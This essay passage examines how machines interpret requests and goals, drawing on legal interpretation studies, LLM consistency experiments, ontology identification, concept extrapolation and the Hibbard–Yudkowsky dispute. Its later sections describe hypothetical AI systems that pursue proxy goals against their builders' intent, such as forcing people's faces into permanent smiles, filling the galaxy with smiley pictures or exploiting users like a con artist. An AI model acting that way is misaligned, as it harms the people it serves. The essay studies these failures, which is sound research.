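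Adding definitions can introduce new mistakes. One version of the wish in the story defines "mother" as the woman who gave birth to the speaker and shares half their genes. If the speaker was adopted, a device that followed this definition would look for somebody else.

Grice's account explains why nobody says these things to a firefighter. Speakers give only as much information as the hearer needs, and a firefighter already knows to bring people out alive. She also considers only a few plans, such as using the stairs, a ladder or a window. The Outcome Pump shares no purpose with its user and searches every outcome that physics allows. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". That is convincing for a device that searches so widely, but less so for a machine limited to the plans a firefighter would consider, because far fewer of the speaker's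 values would affect the choice between them.

In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky objects to reading the story as a prediction that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. He says its point is how much a machine would have to want, rather than how much it could predict or understand. A present-day language model could presumably list most of the conditions above if asked, but that would not show that it would act on them.

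### No vehicles in the park

Courts have much longer experience than engineers of using dictionaries to settle what somebody meant. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers cars. He thought it less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a *penumbra* of debatable cases in which the word alone does not determine the answer. (He later connected such cases with the *open texture* of language, which is about situations that nobody had in mind when they used the word.)

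Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the core depends on what a rule is for. Suppose local patriots want to put a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order and is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep out monuments. Fuller's second example was a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off while sitting upright. Another man has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has done what the words forbid, yet the man with the pillow seems a much better example of what the rule was meant to prevent.

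Fuller's cases resemble the wish in the burning building because in each, an outcome fits the words but not their purpose. Hart could answer that courts need some words with settled meanings, since otherwise nobody could tell in advance what a rule required. Both points are hard to deny. If a park keeper let in any vehicle whose owner had a good reason, the ban on vehicles would soon be unenforceable.

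American judges often look for a text's *ordinary meaning*. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia 2020) describes a common view that this is what the words would communicate to ordinary people. It is distinct from what the speaker meant, and judges have good reasons to look for it instead. Members of a legislature may have voted for the same words with different intentions, and citizens can read a law but can't know what each legislator intended. A dictionary used in law therefore only has to capture how people in general understand a word, which makes law a favourable test for dictionaries. A robot, by contrast, usually has one user, who can often be asked what they meant.

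### Judges, dictionaries and the "ailac"

Tobia tested whether they do. In his first experiment, 206 people recruited online decided whether each of ten things was a vehicle. One group answered questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" A second group had only a dictionary definition with two senses, "a means of carrying or transporting something" and "an agent of transmission". A third had data from a *corpus*, a large searchable collection of texts. This group saw a list of words that often appear near "vehicle", such as "electric", "motor" and "driver", and some sentences that contained it.

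For the second and third groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", so that people could not rely on what they already knew. The corpus method came from Thomas Lee and Stephen Mouritsen, who had used it on the question of vehicles in the park in *Judging Ordinary Meaning* and recommended that judges adopt it.

Tobia repeated the experiment with 25 things and three groups: 96 American judges, 232 students from leading law schools and 201 members of the public. The groups gave very similar answers, so legal training seems to make little difference. All the judges who went by the ordinary word counted a bus as a vehicle, but only 68% of those given the corpus data did. Most judges given the definition counted a baby carrier worn on the shoulders, which hardly anyone would normally call a vehicle. Nearly all of them also counted canoes, bicycles and aeroplanes, while nearly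 all the judges given the corpus data did not. Judges given the definition also departed from the ordinary judgement about Fuller's memorial truck, which was on the list in a version that no longer ran.

A final experiment had 2,835 participants and covered ten words, including "weapon", "food", "furniture" and "carry". The table shows how often people who relied on each source gave the wrong answer. An answer counts as right if more than half of the people who went by the ordinary word gave it.

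| Who judged | What they judged | Wrong with a dictionary | Wrong with corpus data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | "Vehicle" | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| Law students | "Vehicle" | 28.6% | 27.8% |
| Public | "Vehicle" | 33.8% | 32.5% |
| Public | Ten words | 34.2% | 41.9% |

The error rates depend on how many people must call something a vehicle for it to count as one. If the threshold is 90%, the judges' error rate rises to 50.8% with the dictionary and falls to 20.5% with the corpus. Tobia summarises the error rates as mostly between 20% and 35%. On the hardest items, 80% to 100% of the people using a source got the answer wrong. For example, about four in five judges with the corpus data said that an aeroplane was not a vehicle.

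Dictionaries and corpora err in different directions. Tobia asked another group to rate how far each of the original ten things was "technically" a vehicle and how far it was a "prototypical" one, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Dictionary verdicts correlated closely with the "technically" ratings (0.95), and corpus verdicts with the "prototypical" ratings (0.93). People write mostly about typical vehicles, while lexicographers try to write a definition broad enough for all of them. Tobia suggests that a dictionary may be the better guide to a rule against "any and all vehicles", and a corpus to a rule against "cars, trucks, and other vehicles". Someone therefore has to read the rest of the rule to know which source to use.

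These error rates measure how often people go wrong when they rely on the source alone, which is closer to the situation of a machine that has to look a word up. They don't show how often real judges go wrong, since a judge knows what "vehicle" means and can ignore a silly definition. The participants got about one answer in three wrong even though they had a large advantage over such a machine, because they already understood every other word in the definition.

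Sometimes there was also no right answer to find. About half of the people who relied on their ordinary understanding of the word "vehicle" said that a canoe was one, and judges were just as divided. A robot that had to clear a park of vehicles could not learn what to do about canoes from a more accurate record of English.

### A trampoline and a chatbot

In 2024 an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, tried a newer lookup resource, ChatGPT. James Snell, a landscaper, had installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's garden, and someone later sued him. His insurer refused to defend him, as Branch (2024) recounts in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, the court's main opinion. Part of the dispute was whether the work counted as "landscaping", a word the policy did not define. Newsom described how he tried to answer this question in a separate opinion, which Losey (2024) reprinted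 in *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case*.

Newsom began with dictionaries, whose definitions of landscaping differed. Webster's required a change to the plant cover. Oxford also included changes to the shape of the ground and ornamental features, but only to improve how the area looked. Wikipedia included any activity that modified the visible features of an area. Newsom thought that a test based on plants and other natural features would wrongly exclude paths and lights, and that one based on looks would exclude the work he had once done to change the slope of his own yard, which he had certainly considered landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not say why.

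One of Newsom's clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its answer covered practical and aesthetic changes and mentioned paths, fences and water features. Asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT said it could be, and Google's chatbot gave a similar answer. Newsom argued that language models might help judges because the models are trained on an enormous range of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads, and can take account of context. He called his conclusion "a pretty firm 'maybe'" and proposed using the models as one tool among several.

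The court did not need to define "landscaping", because Snell had stated in his insurance application that his work did not include installing recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. The court decided the case on that statement, which no dictionary contained and no chatbot could have learned from ordinary English.

### What the critics found

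In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025), Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, a group of linguists, computer scientists and a legal scholar, dispute Newsom's main argument. They accept that models first learn from a vast amount of text. But models are then trained to follow instructions, and hardly any of the material used for this shows how people talk in daily life, and other models write some of it. People's ratings of a model's answers can also be poor evidence about language. In one public collection of ratings, a model was asked for words that rhyme with "flung" and gave four, only one of which rhymed. The raters gave the answer 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness.

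They also showed that a small change to the question could reverse the answer about the trampoline. Ministral, a small model whose workings are public, agreed that installing a trampoline could be a form of landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?" to the question, it answered that this was not typically landscaping. They used a single output for each question, so the result shows that such reversals happen but not how often. Two other researchers, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. It answered yes 68 times, said 18 times that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that it could be under certain conditions.

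Waldon and colleagues present the reversal as a weakness, and for a court it is one, because a lawyer could adjust the question until the model gave the desired answer. But a person might react the same way in conversation. Someone who asks "Is this landscaping? If not, what would you call it?" seems to have doubts, and a cooperative listener takes them into account. Sensitivity to such hints may make a model better at working out what a user wants but worse at reporting how people generally use a word.

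Other critics object to the practice on broader grounds. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, argue that private interests shape the models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model what "landscaping" means assumes there is one correct answer. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Waldon and colleagues would let judges use the models as debating partners to find overlooked arguments. The debate was still going on in August 2026, when Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* asked whether courts can use language models to interpret insurance policies.

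### Measuring how models interpret disputed words

The largest of these tests used 138 short stories about insurance claims. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models an extract from a policy and an account of a loss, and asked whether the policy covered the loss under ordinary speakers' understanding of a particular word. They asked each question in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or by asking whether the person was *not* covered. They compared the answers with those of more than 1,300 American English speakers, about 30 for each story.

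Across 138 stories and 15 models, a model gave the same verdict for all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of story and model. This is partly because some wordings were confusing, such as asking whether the model disagreed that somebody was not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, giving the same verdict for at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 stories.

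GPT-4 also came closest to human judgement. With the plainest wording, its answers accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought each claim was covered. With the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" that best fitted the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority view 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time.

One of GPT-4's mistakes involved an artist who filled a bath with paint to dip her sculptures in. The bath cracked, and the paint ran through the floor. Her insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that the damage was covered, but only 17% of people agreed, presumably because paint is not water.

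These results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which get much more training after their initial training on text. The models in the study date from 2019 to 2024, most were small, and they had to answer at once without working through the problem. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test the claim that reading a huge amount of text is enough to learn ordinary meaning, and the study is good evidence against that claim.

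A single answer can also hide disagreement among people. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams therefore put each question about vehicles to an older model, GPT-3.5, 100 times and compared the spread of its answers with Tobia's survey. They considered a distribution of answers more useful to a court than the model's single best answer. If half of a model's answers about canoes were "yes", they would match the public's answers better than if all of them were.

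### When to ask

A robot can't bring half a plastic strawberry, so knowing that opinion is divided does not tell it what to do. It can ask, though, which a court interpreting an old statute usually can't. Suppose the robot gives its best guess a probability *p* of being right. Acting on a wrong guess would cost *c*, and asking would cost *a*. If the answer would settle the matter, it should ask when

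(1 − *p*) × *c* > *a*.

The stage manager's robot is 95% sure that she wants the prop. If a mistake would delay the show by five minutes, guessing would delay it by 15 seconds on average, so a question that takes ten seconds is worthwhile. The cook's robot is 99% sure that she wants a real strawberry, and could correct a mistake in one minute. Guessing would lose only 0.6 seconds on average, so it should fetch the fruit. In a burning building, a mistake could kill someone, but so could the time spent on a question.

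The rule works only if *p* is accurate, because a model that is wrongly certain will never ask and one with too little confidence will ask about everything. Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating the probability a model assigns to an answer as a measure of its confidence. Their study also did not test whether the models would notice an unclear case, because the models could answer only yes or no, while the people in the survey could also choose "can't decide". To test the stage manager's robot, developers would have to give it a mix of clear requests and requests with something important missing, then count the questions it failed to ask and those it asked needlessly.

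### What conversation adds to a lookup

Waldon and colleagues give a simple example of what training on requests changes. They asked two OpenAI models to write a haiku about Georgetown University's football team. GPT-4o wrote one. An older model, trained only to continue text, responded with a sentence about a free pass for the winning contributions, as if the request had come from an announcement of a poetry competition. It had evidently learned which sentences tend to follow such a request, but it did not treat the words as a request addressed to it.

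A dictionary also can't distinguish a request from a quotation, a joke or a line in a play. A model trained on requests and answers can learn that "can you reach the strawberries?" is usually a request to pass them, and that someone who asks for a strawberry and then says "no, for the cake" has corrected the robot and given a reason. It can also use what the speaker said earlier, and learn from many other conversations what cooks and stage managers tend to want.

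But all of this is knowledge of what people usually mean. It supplies P(intention | situation) for a typical speaker, and a particular speaker may not be typical. Public sources don't record that this cook is allergic to strawberries and wants one only for decoration, or that she is keeping the last punnet in the fridge for her daughter's birthday. They also don't record that everyone in this theatre calls a certain red cushion "the strawberry", or what the director told the stage manager an hour ago. Snell's insurance application was similar information about a particular case.

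A machine can get some of these facts elsewhere, by looking at the room, reading the props list or remembering earlier conversations. Waldon and colleagues note that ChatGPT by default draws on a user's previous chats, which troubles them because two judges could ask the same question and get different answers. But drawing on previous chats helps someone who wants a strawberry, because the right answer depends on who is asking.

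Other facts are missing because the speaker has not settled them. The cook may never have considered whether a slightly overripe strawberry would do, so there may be no answer to find until the robot asks.

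## Cases the word was never used for

The cook can settle the question of the overripe strawberry as soon as the robot asks. Other questions about strawberries have never come up. Suppose a company grows cells from a strawberry plant in a vat and produces soft red berries that taste right but have no seeds and never hung on a plant. Nobody who wrote a dictionary entry, labelled a photograph or asked for a strawberry had them in mind. A robot could search every record of how people use the word and still not find out whether it applies to these berries, because there may be no answer yet.

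### Open texture, vagueness and ambiguity

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann discussed cases that a word had never been used for. He called the feature of language that allows them *open texture*, a phrase Hart later used in his work on law. Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019) that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither people's use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off an unknown kind of radiation. He thought most words for things in the world have open texture, because people define a word only against the alternatives they have met.

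A word is *ambiguous* if it has more than one established meaning. Someone who says "pass me a strawberry" to a robot beside a fruit bowl and a box of assorted sweets may want the fruit or a strawberry-flavoured sweet. People use the word for both, so the robot only has to find out which one the speaker means.

A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary among familiar cases. After a strawberry flower drops its petals, the green bump behind them swells for weeks, and it doesn't become a strawberry on any particular day. But people know what is changing and could draw a line if they needed one, say at a centimetre across. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives a simple model for "tall". If the height at which people start calling a man tall varies around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man of 185 cm is above it about 84% of the time. A survey could similarly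 estimate how often people would call the growing fruit a strawberry at each size. One could also survey people about the berry from the vat, but many would be making up their minds as they answered.

Waismann held that more exact rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the gaps are. Setting a minimum diameter for strawberries, for example, does not settle the question about vats. Not everyone draws the distinction his way. The encyclopedia treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that he conflates what a word means with what people can know, and that he wrongly treats open texture as possible vagueness. The dispute matters little for a robot, which mainly has to determine whether the question has an answer.

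Many philosophers think there is usually a right answer for words that name natural kinds, such as "gold" or, in the Twin Earth story, "water", because scientists can discover what the usual samples have in common. The berry from the vat has strawberry DNA, but that doesn't settle whether it is a strawberry, because a strawberry leaf has the same DNA and isn't one. Shapiro and Roberts also point out that people classify things for many purposes. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges.

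When a new case turns up, a community can decide whether the word applies, let the word have a wider and a narrower use, or invent new terms. "Mother" once needed no qualification, because the woman who produced the egg also gave birth to the child. Now that these can be different women, English has "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Lexicographers can record such a decision only after people have made it.

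### The islanders and the aeroplane

The philosopher Mark Wilson told a story in 1982 about people on an isolated island where every bird flies and nothing else does. They have a word that a visitor would translate as "bird". If the islanders first see an aeroplane crossing the sky, they call it a bird, and aeroplanes are "birds" from then on. If the aeroplane crashes unseen in the forest and they first find the wreck, they don't call it a bird, and when they later see another one in the air, they conclude that some things that fly are not birds.

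Either way, the islanders think they are using the word as they always have. Before the aeroplane came, they believed that only birds could fly and that all birds were alive. They now have to give up one of these beliefs, and which one depends on where they happened to see the aeroplane first. Their earlier usage fits both choices equally well, so it gives no reason to call either a mistake. Both "flying thing" and "bird" are also sensible concepts, so neither choice is strange in the way that "grue" is.

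Someone who thinks the word always named a natural kind could still say that the islanders are wrong to call aeroplanes birds. Jackman, in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, instead argues that later usage helps to fix what a word meant earlier, because people often interpret older speakers' words as having a more definite meaning than usage at the time could support. On this view, the islanders' grandparents would have meant "flying thing" or "bird" depending on where an aeroplane turned up after they died. One can avoid this odd result by saying that the word's meaning was unsettled in the grandparents' time.

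Jackman's view would not help a robot that has to act now. If he is right, there may already be a fact about whether the berry from the vat is a strawberry, but that fact depends on what people will say later. The robot might also influence what they say. If a popular robot model brought such berries to everyone who asked for strawberries, and few people complained, the word could come to include them partly because of the robots' guess.

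### When the system's picture of the world changes

A machine can face an undecided case without meeting a new object, if it revises its model of what familiar objects are. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of specifying a machine with vast computing power that would make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because its definition is unusually precise. He measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms, and defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons.

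*Ontology identification*, a companion article, describes programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their machine represents the world as indivisible atoms of various types, and its goal is to maximise the number of carbon-type atoms with four carbon neighbours. Then experiments reveal that atoms have nuclei. A sensible chemist would conclude that carbon atoms had always had six protons in their nuclei, and carry on. The article calls this step *utility rebinding* and says nobody has a formula for it.

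Without that step, the machine could behave strangely. Suppose it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such universe that explains the experiments contains a gigantic computer that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the machine's camera receives. The machine would then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. It would place no value on real diamonds, because they contain none of the indivisible carbon atoms its goal refers to.

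A machine that redefined carbon sensibly would still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have had a view on it. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 only because he knew about neutrons when he wrote it. "Ontology identification" compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has to decide how much to care about an animal that has only some of them, and the new definition may settle this without anyone noticing.

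Scientists can drop a concept that has stopped being useful, as physicists dropped the ether. *Value generalisation theory of change* points out that a machine told to avoid human suffering can't drop "suffering" in the same way. It has to extend the concept, which involves moral choices that observation can't settle. "Ontology identification" predicts that a system will face this problem long before it discovers new physics, when it merely finds a more efficient way to represent the same things.

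### De Blanc's translation method

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc had already worked out a four-step method for some very simple cases. He considers an agent whose goal gives a score to each state of its old model of the world. The agent now believes a new model with different states and needs a score for each of those.

1. Write each model as a finite list of states. For each state, give the probability of every result of every action, and of everything the agent might sense there.
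2. Look for a translation *φ* from new states to old ones and another, *ψ*, from old states to new ones. A translation can divide one state among several, for example half to one and half to another.
3. Adjust both translations until each model can imitate the other. If *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the old and new models' predictions about an action, then *ψT*₀*φ* should be close to *T*₁. In words, translating a new state into the old model, predicting what the action does there and translating back should give nearly the same result as using the new model directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will sense.
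4. Score each new state by translating it into old states and averaging their scores:

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*o* | *s*) × *U*₀(*o*), summed over the old states *o*.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The first score column in the table is for this goal. The second applies De Blanc's translation to a goal he did not test, standing on the third square from the left.

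| New square | Old square it translates to | Score if the goal was the right-hand end | Score if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method gives the intuitive answer for de Blanc's goal, since the agent goes to the new right-hand end. With the other goal, the agent would go to the fourth square. That is correct if the programmer wanted the agent next to the last square, but wrong if she wanted it two steps from the left-hand door. In the four-square corridor, one square met both descriptions, so she may never have considered which she meant. The method chooses between the two descriptions by how well the models' structures match, which isn't evidence of what she wanted.

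De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite models, requires too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and the same possible actions. Even for the corridor, his program produced different translations from different random starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs.

### Listing the ways a concept could extend

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the test for grounded symbols, would have the machine keep several translations instead of picking the best one. He uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the features that define a goal no longer occur together, and *concept extrapolation* for extending the concept to cases where this happens. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines the second term as taking a concept or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general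 one. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. The concept of energy before relativity leads fairly directly to the one after it, but the everyday idea of temperature has led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels.

His main example is an AI trained on videos of happy humans. The training data fits at least two goals, making more happy humans and making more videos of them. The second fits the data perfectly, and an AI that pursued only that goal might fill the universe with videos. *Value extrapolation partially resolves symbol grounding* proposes that the AI list both goals and pursue both, with diminishing returns on each. The AI might still make a vast number of videos, but it would also make people happy.

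Diminishing returns matter because videos are cheap. Suppose the AI spends a share *s* of its resources on happy humans and the rest on videos, and that each unit of resources produces *a* happy humans or *b* videos. If it simply adds up humans and videos, it will spend everything on whichever is cheaper. Armstrong suggests adding logarithms instead, which gives

ln(*as*) + ln(*b*(1 − *s*)).

This is highest when *s* is one half, whatever *a* and *b* are, so the AI uses half its resources on people, however few resources a video takes to make.

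One reader objected that a detailed model of the world allows an enormous number of possible goals, not just two. By the same arithmetic, if the AI gives equal weight to a million goals that compete for resources, making humans happy gets a millionth of the resources. Another reader replied that many of these goals would be variants of "make humans happy", and that satisfying one would largely satisfy the rest. Whether this answers the objection depends on what fraction of the goals are such variants, which nobody has measured.

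Armstrong answers that the AI needs to consider only those possible meanings of its concept that actually give different results in the new cases it receives. He gives the example of labelled pictures with one handwritten digit above another, where both are always 0 or both are always 1. The label could refer to the top digit, the bottom digit, or any single curve of either. Which possibilities are worth listing depends on the unlabelled pictures the system is given later. If these include a 0 above a 1, the system needs to separate top from bottom, but it can ignore the individual curves as long as each digit's curves still appear together.

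Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, raised a harder case, in which someone wants a high bank balance. This goal could be extended to mean that they will always want one, or that they want one until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length and want a low one after that. From then on the two goals are opposites, so no compromise can satisfy both. Armstrong conceded that combining goals in this way was more of a placeholder than a finished method. He would ignore sudden reversals, much as scientists ignore grue, unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at one. This is reasonable, but it relies on the AI already sharing people's sense of which changes are relevant.

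Other readers thought the proposal sidesteps grounding, because an AI that makes people happy only by covering every possibility has not worked out what the videos were about. One reader called this an argument that grounding is "a non-problem" for alignment. Armstrong makes the stronger claim that "happy humans" should be fairly easy to find among the candidates. The videos fit real human happiness far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, so a system with a good model of the world should rank it high on the list. He told Filan that he strongly believed this but had not proved it.

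### Tests of the proposal

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, tested the idea on pictures. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* describes a collection in which every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The system also gets unlabelled pictures, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or the reverse. It must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, so that a person can choose between them. A system that read only the words would average 75%, because it would get every word and half the expressions right. The company's method scored 92.5% when one unlabelled picture in ten was a mismatch.

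This shows that a system can find two rival meanings in data whose labels don't distinguish them. But the test's designers knew there were two meanings. One commenter compared the task to sorting unlabelled pictures into groups, and noted that a system would need more than two classifiers to handle every possible split.

A second test used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the rewards equally well. *Alignment can improve generalisation* reports that when the coin could be anywhere, an ordinary agent usually ran right and did only slightly better than a baseline that moved or jumped right at random. Aligned AI's "prudent" agent, which pursued both goals, beat the baseline by twice the ordinary agent's margin. Another version showed a person one picture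 of success under each goal and asked which was correct. After that single answer, it beat the baseline by more than four times the ordinary agent's margin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead proposes training the agent in situations that distinguish the intended goal from its rivals. Developers don't have to know the rival goals in advance, but they must be able to create such situations, and the reward in them must reliably favour the intended goal. The second condition fails for the berry from the vat, because nobody has decided whether to reward the robot for bringing it.

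Armstrong now calls the wider problem *value generalisation*. His 2026 essay *Value generalisation 2* argues that language models discuss concepts well but often fail to notice when a description doesn't fit the situation. He tested Claude Fable 5 with a disguised version of the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by producing a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a man grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and argues that the fellow is too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude recognised the resemblance to the story but never suggested that the fellow might be a chicken. A single prompt written to mislead is weak evidence, and many people would probably fall for it too. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), Armstrong lists a small research team and outside funding among his programme's needs, and solutions to its main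 problems among its intended results.

### Follow the nearest example, ask, or refuse

A robot that meets an undecided case can treat it like the most similar case it knows. This works for a strawberry of an unfamiliar colour, and it is roughly what the islanders did. The result depends on what the robot counts as similar. The berry from the vat tastes much like a garden strawberry, but its origin is closer to that of meat grown from cells.

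Asking did best in CoinRun, and it has wide support as a policy for AI agents. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified if its words and context don't determine which actions the user intended, and recommends that the agent ask or hold off when necessary instead of picking a reading arbitrarily. *LHAW* (2026) creates test cases by deleting or blurring a detail in clear instructions and listing the questions an agent should then ask. These tests have right answers because the original instructions included the missing detail.

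A person asked about the berry from the vat has to make a decision, and the wording of the question may influence it. The robot could ask the cook whether she would accept a ripe strawberry grown without pesticides, or whether a lump of cultured plant cells would do. She might well say yes to the first and no to the second, although both describe the same berry. A fair question would have to mention whatever she would care about, such as the taste, the missing seeds and the vat. An answer about the goal, and not just the object in front of the robot, can at least settle many later cases.

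The third policy is to refuse to act until somebody has decided. For a dessert, this does very little harm. "Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation" mentions machines that prescribe medicine or rescue people from disasters, and raises the question of what a system trained only on adults should do when it meets a child. The prescribing machine should probably stop and call a doctor. But if the rescue machine refused to carry a baby out of a fire because all its examples were adults, there might be no time to ask anyone, and the baby could die. It should follow the nearest example and treat the baby as a person to be saved.

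To use any of these policies selectively, the machine first has to detect that a case is undecided. Novelty alone is a poor sign, because every situation is new in some respect, such as its date.

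## Knowing what was meant and pursuing it

A robot could recognise every strawberry, work out which one the stage manager wanted, stop to ask about the berry from the vat, and still bring her something else, because its goal did not depend on any of that. Many people find this hard to believe of a very capable machine, because they assume that if it can work out what we meant, it will do it.

The premise is easy to accept, since language models usually work out what people mean by everyday requests, and better models should do so more often. But the conclusion also requires the machine to use what it has worked out when it chooses an action. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a robot's internal activity often identified the object in the instruction while its arm went to the usual one. The machine also has to use its knowledge to give people what they meant, because knowing what someone wants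 can also help exploit them, as when a con artist studies his victim's wishes to take her money. And the machine has to keep serving people when it can do things that were impossible for it during training.

### Tiny smiling faces

An early dispute about this reasoning began with a column in a computer graphics magazine. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected controlling intelligent machines with laws, because laws are ambiguous and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give the machines emotions instead. Developers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, so that human happiness rewarded the machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

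Hibbard proposed more than a machine that counts smiles, though people sometimes unfairly describe his plan that way. He also wanted the machines to predict people's future happiness and to value things such as health and wealth. He warned against using a single number such as average happiness, since a machine might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives her energy to whichever one needs it.

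Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a huge number of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's definition of happiness as well as people would. He argued that the machine would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace the people. Hibbard replied in May 2003 that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, so it would come to connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends. He compared this to a baby, who loves its mother at first for warmth and milk, and later for much more. Hibbard wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

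This is a good description of how a person's values can grow, but it doesn't show that a machine's would grow the same way. A drug addict can have an accurate model of what makes a good life and still want the drug.

In a draft book chapter of 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with microscopic pictures of smiley faces and asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard complained in a mailing-list message of June 2006 that Yudkowsky had confused the proposal with one kind of neural network, assumed that its builders would do a poor job, and ignored a newer version from 2004. In that version, the machine would keep learning what happiness is, guided by whether the people it recognised agreed. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario contradicts itself because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley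 face from a human face.

A machine can know what its developers meant without pursuing it if different parts of the machine do the knowing and set the goal. In Hibbard's 2001 proposal, a simple machine learns to recognise happiness, and developers build what it learned into a far more capable one. The capable machine could know that a microscopic smiley face is not a happy person while the built-in recogniser still rewarded it for making them. Hibbard's best answer is that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human being.

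*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that labelled pictures of smiles don't determine whether a microscopic smile counts, for the same reason that labelled strawberries don't settle every question about strawberries. Hibbard finds the answer obvious because he knows what he wants the machine to do. Someone sorting paintings would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

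The other argument is that a machine could have a perfect concept of a human smile, as Hibbard wants, and still do harm. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles and make copies. It still understands what a smile is, but its builders made a mistake when they rewarded smiles because smiles usually go with something they cared about.

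Better recognition has weakened the first argument but not the second. The first still has some force, since a classifier can call a slightly altered apple a toaster. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, accepted something close to the second. By then he had described the goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction", and he now thought that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still considered the claim about smiley faces wrong, and called it moot. He was probably right that a very capable machine would know the difference, but by his own account this would not have made his design safe.

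### Would a clever machine doubt its own goal?

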